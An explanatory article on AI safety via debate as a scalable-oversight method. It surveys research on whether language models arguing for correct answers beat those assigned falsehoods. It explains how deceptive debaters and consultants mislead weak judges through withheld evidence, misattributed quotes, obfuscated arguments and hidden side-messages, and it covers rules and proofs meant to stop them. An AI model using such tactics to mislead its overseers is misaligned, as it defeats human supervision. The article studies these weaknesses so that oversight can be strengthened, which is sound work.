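# Whether truthful arguments beat deceptive ones when language models persuade one another

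## What it means for truth to have an advantage

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can try to persuade one another that an answer is correct. Researchers stage such arguments to find out whether a speaker convinces more often when it has the correct answer. They do this mainly to help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The usual training method rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train the model merely to sound truthful. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that supervisors could instead listen to two systems argue, but this helps only if lies are harder to defend than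 to refute.

In one such argument, from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, debated who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story. One copy had to argue that Teena joins her neighbour Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy their lunch. The other had to argue that Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. It accurately quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Its opponent replied that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. The human judge, who could not read the story, correctly chose the prospecting answer with 85 percent confidence. In other runs, a third language model was the judge.

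The correct side does not always win. Another debate asked what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth compare jobs. Paul is doing research for a meat trust and the other visitor scouts for thrill-seeking tourists, but the lines that both debaters quoted do not identify Paul as the speaker. The debater with the wrong answer attributed the tourist line to Paul, while the debater with the right answer kept repeating one unhelpful quotation. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence.

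*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews reasons to expect the correct side to win more often, and reasons to doubt it. A true account is consistent with itself and with the evidence, so its defender has no contradictions to explain away. Some psychologists also hold that human reasoning evolved to catch misleading claims. However, a false account can be adapted to whatever the listener finds most plausible, because it doesn't have to fit the facts. A good enough search for persuasive text might even find what Jones and Bergen call "supernormal arguments", which satisfy a listener's sense of plausibility without being true.

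### Three claims under one phrase

"Truth has an advantage" can mean at least three things. The basic claim is that, other things equal, a speaker wins more often when assigned to argue for the correct answer than when assigned, in a fresh run, to argue for an incorrect one.

A stronger claim is that this gap widens as speakers become more persuasive. Persuasiveness here means how often judges side with a speaker, whether or not the speaker is right. Supervisors have reason to care about this trend at least as much as about the present gap, since they will presumably face more persuasive speakers than today's. Khan and colleagues found that the gap widened as persuasiveness increased when two models argued against each other, but narrowed when one model argued alone.

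Another claim is that the listener gives more correct answers after hearing the arguments than it would have without them. This improvement is what a supervisor wants, but a truth advantage does not guarantee it.

Truth can have an advantage in a debate even when the debate makes the listener less accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions alone and gets 80 right. It then hears two equally skilled speakers argue each question, and sides with the correct one 70 times. Each speaker therefore wins 70 percent of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 30 percent when arguing for the incorrect one. This is a truth advantage of 40 percentage points, but the listener gets ten fewer questions right than it did alone.

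The speakers' arguments did not produce the 40-point advantage in this example. If the speakers had produced gibberish and the listener had ignored it, the correct side would have won 80 times out of 100 because of what the listener already knew. The arguments reduced the advantage that the correct side already had. Even if the speakers improved so that the correct side won 75 times instead of 70, the listener would still do better alone.

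Something like this happens with real models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be due to chance (p = .068). Siding with the correct debater 79 percent of the time is a large truth advantage, but there is no sign that the debates made the judge more accurate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent.

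### Who speaks, and what the listener can check

Debate is one of three main settings that experimenters use. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a model or a person, decides between them. The judge can test each debater's claims against the other's objections. Khan and colleagues ran debates of three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time after reading all the earlier rounds.

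The design of a debate determines what else the judge can check. In some debates, the judge sees the whole problem and can also use its own knowledge. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. The researchers used software to mark every quotation that matched the story word for word, and they instructed the judge to trust only those. They concede that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not tell. Even with the tool, the judge can verify little. A match guarantees only that the words occur in the story, and the judge of the Tangier debate needed to know who speaks them.

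In consultancy, the judge hears a single speaker, with no opponent, argue for an answer that is wrong half of the time. The judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate and as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a rater also faces a single system that nobody contradicts. The judge can check quotations and ask about weak points, but nobody supplies what the speaker leaves out. In one of Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the question was why nobody in a town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. He is an interstellar visitor, and the story contains a line about his travels from a home near the star Canopus. The model had to argue that he was using a false name, so it never quoted the line. The judge asked directly whether Gorka might be a visitor from space, got more quotations about puzzled townspeople, and chose the false-name answer.

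In a group discussion, each participant, or peer, gives its own answer and reads the others' answers. There is no separate judge, and every listener has a position to keep or abandon. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tests a minimal version of this setting. A model answers a multiple-choice question, reads six short messages such as "I go with (B)", and answers again. The experimenters filled in the messages from templates and included no reasons, so the model can rely only on how many peers chose each answer and on what it already knows.

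### Win rates, ratings and revisions

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the two results. A debater whose average exceeds one half is more persuasive than its opponent. This measure is useful because a supervisor can calculate it without knowing the correct answers.

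A win rate depends on the opposition, however. To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues converted win rates into ratings with the Elo system, which ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates, with one model fixed at zero, because only differences matter. To study truth, Khan and colleagues then brought in the answer key and gave every debater two ratings, one for when it argues the correct answer (Eᶜ) and one for when it argues the incorrect answer (Eᴵ). When debater 1 has the correct answer,

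P(truth wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

Suppose two copies of one model debate each other, and the model's correct rating is 100 points above its incorrect rating. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the copy arguing for the correct answer wins about 64 percent of the debates. A gap of 200 points makes the exponent −0.5 and raises the win rate to about 76 percent. With no gap, each copy wins half the time. The claim that the advantage grows with persuasiveness means that the difference Eᶜ − Eᴵ is larger for debaters with a higher overall rating.

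Truth can have an advantage, other things equal, and still usually lose when the more skilled debater argues for the falsehood. For example, a strong debater might have a rating of 200 when arguing for the correct answer and 100 when arguing for the incorrect one, while a weak debater has ratings of 50 and −50. Both are rated 100 points higher when arguing for the truth. When the strong debater has the correct answer, it leads by 250 points and truth wins about 81 percent of the time. When they swap sides, the strong debater still leads by 50 points, and truth wins only about 43 percent of the time.

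Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer after hearing the arguments. Khan and colleagues measured it for debate with two copies of the same model, so that neither side has more skill. For consultancy, they averaged accuracy over the model's two assignments, arguing for the correct answer and arguing for the wrong one, so persuasiveness alone does not raise the average. Suppose a model convinces the judge 90 percent of the time when it is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct 90 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, which averages to 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

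For group discussions the natural measures track changes of mind. Qu and colleagues write t for the correct answer, a₀ for the model's initial answer and a_f for its final one, and define

harmful revision rate = P(a_f ≠ t | a₀ = t),

beneficial revision rate = P(a_f = t | a₀ ≠ t).

The harmful rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Because the two groups differ in size, comparing the rates does not show whether listening improves accuracy. If a share A of the initial answers is correct, and h and b are the harmful and beneficial rates, accuracy afterwards is A(1 − h) + (1 − A)b. The hypothetical listener above might have gone from 80 to 70 by abandoning 20 of its 80 correct answers (h = 25 percent) and correcting 10 of its 20 wrong ones (b = 50 percent). Its accuracy would then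 have fallen even though its beneficial rate was twice its harmful rate. A listener that starts at 80 percent accuracy improves only if its beneficial rate is more than four times its harmful rate.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models dispute people's answers to two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The models persuaded people 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 percent of the time when arguing for a falsehood. The first figure is a beneficial revision rate, the second is a harmful revision rate, and the ten-point difference is a truth advantage. If these rates held for everyone, listening to a model that always disagreed would lower the score of anyone who started out right on more than about 53 percent of the questions.

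### Arguing for a falsehood and lying

Papers in this field often call a speaker "deceptive" or "dishonest", usually meaning that the experimenters assigned it an answer they knew to be false. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), for example, one model receives the correct answer and explains it neutrally, another receives a known falsehood and defends it with complete confidence, and a third picks between them.

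Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, argue that a liar must believe the claim to be false, and object that experiments with an answer key reduce lying to defending the wrong option. For example, a model that would get a hard physics question wrong on its own is mistaken, not lying, when it defends that wrong answer, and if assigned the right answer, it argues for something it would have denied. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, so researchers who want to draw the distinction usually use the answer a model gives consistently when it has not been assigned a side. Jones and Bergen take a similar approach, applying the term "strategic deception" to a system that can produce true output but selectively produces misleading output when instructions or rewards favour it.

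The distinction affects how to interpret a measured truth advantage, because developers train most models to be honest and some of them give up when told to defend a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, models conceded in 8 percent of the cases where they had the false answer and in one of 1,467 where they had the true one. Concessions were rarer in the sample behind the 81 and 71 percent figures (12 of 677 conversations), but removing them left the truth advantage just short of statistical significance (p = .053). Khan and colleagues gave both debaters nearly identical instructions, partly because judge accuracy would be 100 percent and the experiment would be useless if the debater with the wrong answer always surrendered. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, by contrast, only the speaker with the falsehood was told to be persuasive. Its results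 bear on whether a forceful falsehood can beat a plainly stated truth, but they cannot isolate a truth advantage because the speakers differ in style as well as correctness.

Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer in their experiments was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so the models may simply argue better for their default answer. If that is the whole explanation, truth's advantage would disappear on questions where the model's default is wrong, which are the questions where a supervisor most needs help.

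## The debate game and its proofs that honesty can win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for training AI systems. Two copies of a model read a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards whatever wins, as it does for programs that learn Go by playing against themselves.

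The debaters choose their own answers, unlike in Khan and colleagues' debates, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both to choose true answers, since a debater that picks a false one gives its opponent something to attack. After training, a user can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues start from the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate it with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday, in which Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

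The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and this debate follows a single branch of it, leaving out topics such as beaches and Alaska's summer weather. If both debaters make the best move available each time, the result of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur Go player can get a fair idea of which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play one game, without understanding the moves.

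### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support the premise with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

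On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check: filling in a very large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed grid is not. An opponent extends its reach again. Suppose the question q is whether White can make a move in a board game that leaves Black without a good reply. One debater names the move, the other names Black's best reply, and H only has to look at the resulting position. In symbols, the claim is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is a move x such that, for every reply y, H accepts. Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every":

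∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

By a textbook result, formulas of this kind with a polynomial number of rounds can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. So if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. As far as anyone knows, that is far more than the judge could decide with a single adviser.

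Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate such a debate. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. She must also state how many are below 500 million, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from some arithmetic, this is the only test the judge has to do, instead of a billion.

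Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", because no real model has unlimited computing power. They argue that, in principle, a judge's weakness need not limit what the judge can supervise.

### A debate in pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels (those in the pen strokes). The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits correctly from six random nonzero pixels and 48.2 percent from four.

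Two game-playing programs, both with access to the whole image, then debated before this judge. One claimed the true digit and the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, and at the end the judge chose between the two digits. Neither program could fake a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading pixels. Both planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would rule, so the dishonest program could exploit weaknesses in the judge.

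With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9 percent of the pictures, and with four it won on 85.2 percent. This measure is demanding because the liar tried all nine wrong digits on every picture and needed only one to succeed.

The liar did much better when it did not have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest program's win rate dropped to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. When the honest program moved first with four pixels, its win rate was 51.0 percent, only slightly above the judge's score on random pixels. An uncommitted liar can choose whichever wrong digit fits the pixels already revealed, while a liar that has committed to a 9 must make every pixel fit a 9.

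Most of the successful lies passed off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the programs could reveal only nonzero pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest program would have to show an empty spot where the 8 has a stroke, which the rules did not allow. If they are right, the size of the honest program's advantage depended on what evidence it could show.

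The experiment also tests debaters that see more than the judge, an advantage that is easier to arrange than better reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving later raised "the dimension along which the debaters know more" as an open question, since the advantage may be knowledge in one task and reasoning in another.

### What the theorem takes for granted

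The theorem guarantees that the honest side has a winning strategy, but training might never find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge will rule. Real debaters have to learn this from verdicts. The researchers constructed problems on which two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

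The theorem also requires a judge who rules correctly on the last small step. Irving and colleagues worry that people may not. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may start from premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rate arguments by whether one already agrees with their conclusions. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people are above it.

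Occasional wrong verdicts can do more damage in debate training than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. A learner trained on labelled examples can get its error rate down to roughly the share of labels that are wrong, but Lechner and colleagues proved that debate has no such guarantee. For some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes in total when the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. These problems are worst cases constructed for the proof, so the result doesn't show how often such damage occurs.

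### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. A debater with unlimited computing power would know this, but a real debater may know that a claim is false without being able to find the error.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They changed the rules to defeat several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

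Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a 1,000-step argument whose conclusion depends on every step. Exactly one step is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the answer is wrong, so it knows the argument has a flaw, but it can only guess where. On average, it picks the false step in one debate out of 1,000. In the rest, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater wins. The honest debater would need about 700 debates for an even chance of finding the flaw at least once.

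If the judge instead refused to trust any long argument that a single error would ruin, the judge would reject true answers along with false ones. Some true answers rest on sound arguments of 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is a flaw somewhere. The judge can hardly tell this situation from one in which the argument really is flawed, because in both, one debater defends a long argument, the other says that something in it is wrong, and the step that the judge checks turns out to be true. Checking all 1,000 steps would tell them apart, but a judge who can do that has little need of a debate.

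Arguments like this are not hard to make. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about even odds of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with another subclaim. If the answer is wrong, the debater eventually collects enough false assumptions to defend it, without knowing which of its assumptions are false.

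Barnes and Christiano offer an example from cryptography only as an illustration. A quick test shows that the huge number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some point X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. A judge might learn to distrust this trick because factoring is known to be hard, but Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar warning sign in the arguments about physics.

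The problem goes away when an argument can survive some errors. If the conclusion would still hold with 100 false steps out of 1,000, a wrong conclusion must rest on more than 100 false steps, and a debater who picks a step at random will find a false one more than a tenth of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted for arguments either robust in this way or short enough to search, but they believe many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

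### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

This defeats the 1,000-step lie because the honest debater can predict how a person would judge each step. It goes through all 1,000, finds the false one and points to it. The honest debater needs little more computing than the reasoning itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

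The researchers also cover judgements on which people disagree. For example, a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out as flawed. It has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75 percent. If the opponent challenges this figure, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree. This version is efficient only if small errors in such figures cannot add up to a large change in the final answer.

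The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read when one debater writes out a computation and a second debater points to an error. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate the second debater picked, and three for that gate's output and two inputs. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

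Doubly-efficient debate works only when there is a complete argument that is short enough to write down and made of steps that people can judge. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that would take impossibly long to spell out. It could instead state its reasoning in large steps and expand only those that the opponent disputes, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up essay, explains that this brings the original problem back. Some of the large steps may be claims that neither debater can evaluate, so the opponent no longer knows which one to dispute.

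### Prover-estimator debate

A newer set of rules spares the honest side from having to find the flaw. It first appeared in 2025, but the main theorem contained an error, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have corrected. One debater, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities. Slightly simplified, a debate goes as follows:

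1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that this probability favours its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also state how they are connected, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
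4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply about the claim. If the estimator first gave the claim 30 percent and its new figures imply 80 percent, a prover that bet on "too low" wins in proportion to the 50-point gap. A prover that bet on "too high" loses as much.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim. In the last round, the program compares the estimator's probability with a human judgement.

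The stakes grow each round. An estimator that lies at the start must either contradict itself later or contradict the human at the end, and by then the stakes are high enough that an honest prover wins back more than it has lost.

Now suppose the prover presents the 1,000-step lie, with all the steps as subclaims in a single round. The estimator knows that the answer is wrong and gives it a probability of zero. It then states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. These figures agree with its earlier zero, so the prover has no inconsistency to bet on. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, and the estimator's 99.9 percent is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The prover earns next to nothing, although nobody has found the flaw. (A real debate would reach the 1,000 steps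 over several rounds, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each.)

The researchers prove two guarantees. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum expected reward against any estimator, however powerful, if it can break the problem into subclaims that it knows how to answer and the argument is "stable". The second, soundness, limits the reward for dishonest provers. For every prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward according to how often it answers correctly. For example, a prover that is right on 80 percent of questions can get only about 80 percent of the honest prover's guaranteed minimum against that estimator. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers, although any single debate can still go wrong.

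Stability measures how much the conclusion depends on small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being reversed, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being reversed. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being reversed and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, reversing one step is enough to change the conclusion. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of being reversed, so ρ is 1,000.

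A true argument with 1,000 essential steps therefore does no better than a false one. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false and give each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true, and an honest prover can show only that one of these figures is slightly too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true answers will earn little for the sake of safety, since lies also earn little, even when they rest on unstable arguments.

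Another limitation of the soundness proof is that it constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would still have to find it. Guan and Hou have since tried to train language models under these rules in *When Debate Fails*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how debate could support a wider argument that an AI system is safe.

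### What no rules can fix

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler move. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob then shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues from there.

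Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact most do not. She must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

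These rules work for the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. On every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's chance of catching a lie in a single debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With 99 subclaims per round, a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is at least one in 64, so Bob needs to repeat the debate a few hundred times to be almost sure of catching the lie. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. However, the guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with a correct answer while choosing its arguments to convey other information to the judge.

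Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules that treat human judgement as a black box, answering one question at a time, can do substantially better. Finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries to that judgement, counting the debaters' own predictions of what a person would say. For an argument with 1,000 essential steps, this means going through roughly the whole argument, as the honest side does in doubly-efficient debate.

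Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that one false step can ruin. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters be required to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

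## Debates about a text that the judge cannot read

Early tests on reading questions found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a question about a story of some 5,000 words and 90 seconds to search the story. Two writers had each picked excerpts and written an argument for one of the answers. The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then tested rebuttals, which didn't help either. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2 percent when they also read arguments and rebuttals. Michael and colleagues got the first positive result a year later, after taking the story away from the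 judge. When people did the arguing, most of them university debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time in debate and 74 percent in consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the scores were 78 and 80 percent, which is no real difference.

### How the 2024 debates worked

Khan and colleagues were the next to try language models as debaters on these stories, and they did find a benefit. Their questions came from QuALITY, the collection of reading questions that the earlier teams had used. The judge again could not see the stories, which were typically about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Each question had two answers to choose from, the correct one and the wrong one that test readers had found most tempting.

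In each of the three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. The researchers needed these limits because GPT-4-Turbo, their main model judge, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. The software that checked quotations ignored capitalisation and punctuation. At first, the model judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. It gave them less weight only after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

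To make the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling:

1. The debater writes N different arguments for the next round, for example 16.
2. Another model, the preference model, reads each candidate beside a stand-in reply from the opponent, which merely asserts that the opponent's answer is better. Like the judge, the preference model cannot see the story.
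3. The preference model gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer after reading that candidate.
4. The candidate with the highest probability goes into the debate.

None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer. Like training debaters to win, the method selects whatever convinces a judge, so it can indicate what such training might do while using less compute.

GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 candidates each time, then argued 47 questions before 21 human judges and before language models. The judges chose the correct answer this often:

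| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story answered 92.5 percent of the questions correctly, so debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading. The comparison with unaided people is less exact because they answered a separate set of 24 questions. Debate also beat consultancy when models judged a larger set of 400 questions.

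People's confidence also indicated how accurate their verdicts were. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and people judged 94 percent of those correctly. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which answers need another look.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

To find out what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters also differed in how many candidate arguments they chose from, between 1 and 32, and in whether another model criticised their drafts first. Each debater faced four opponents of similar strength and argued both sides of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

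The paper's central finding is that debaters in these matches earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and that the gap between their ratings for correct and incorrect answers, Eᶜ − Eᴵ, was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

Each debater also argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. The same was true with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, even though the arguments had been selected to suit GPT-4-Turbo. The match between selector and judge still mattered. When a version of GPT-4 without chat training selected the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them, accuracy was lower and depended less on the debaters' skill.

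There is less evidence that the trend holds for human judges. In the main experiment, people judged a debater with a rating of 141. Khan and colleagues also showed people debates by two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60. Accuracy was lower with both, but it was nearly the same for the two despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. A rating from model judges is evidently a rough guide to what convinces people.

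In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing from more candidate arguments helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for incorrect answers. Selection may also favor deceptive tactics that the model would rarely use otherwise.

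Part of this decline is simple arithmetic, though. Let c be how often the judge believes a consultant with the correct answer, and w how often it believes one with the wrong answer. Then

persuasiveness = (c + w)/2,

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w)/2.

Suppose the judge believes consultants 90 percent of the time overall, and half of them argue for the wrong answer. Even if the judge always believes the correct ones, it must believe the wrong ones 80 percent of the time, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60 percent. If it believes every consultant, its accuracy is exactly 50 percent. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) noted that Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Any consultancy would have scored badly with a judge that believed consultants so often.

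Debate has no such ceiling, because the two speakers compete for one verdict and can't both win more often. If both become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy changes only if one side gains more than the other. An opponent therefore removes the reward for sounding convincing in ways that help right and wrong speakers equally, but the advantages that remain won't necessarily favour the truth.

Michael's group later repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge and with debaters trained on the same kind of stories. According to Michael, debate was the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the speakers improved.

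### What an opponent adds

When consultancies failed, it was usually through omission, as in the one about Haron Gorka. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues put the figure at 52 percent for their human consultants. A judge cannot easily tell when a consultant is withholding evidence, because an honest consultant also offers no contrary evidence when none exists. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has good reason to quote the missing passage.

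Judges can also learn from what an opponent fails to refute. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more of the story than their debaters did, about 400 characters of new text per round compared with 360. Consultancy sessions also ran longer, averaging four rounds instead of 2.7. Yet judges did worse with consultants than with debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants rely on quotations because judges have no reason to trust their claims, whereas a claim that an opponent fails to refute becomes more believable without further evidence.

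In debates, by contrast, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly in 67 percent of the failures that Khan and colleagues examined. Often it never used a line in the story that would have settled the question. A more skilled debater would make this mistake less often, while a more skilled consultant would hide evidence better, which could explain why skill helps the judge in debate and hurts in consultancy. However, a more skilled liar in a debate would also be better at explaining away the decisive line, and error counts cannot show which improvement will have the larger effect.

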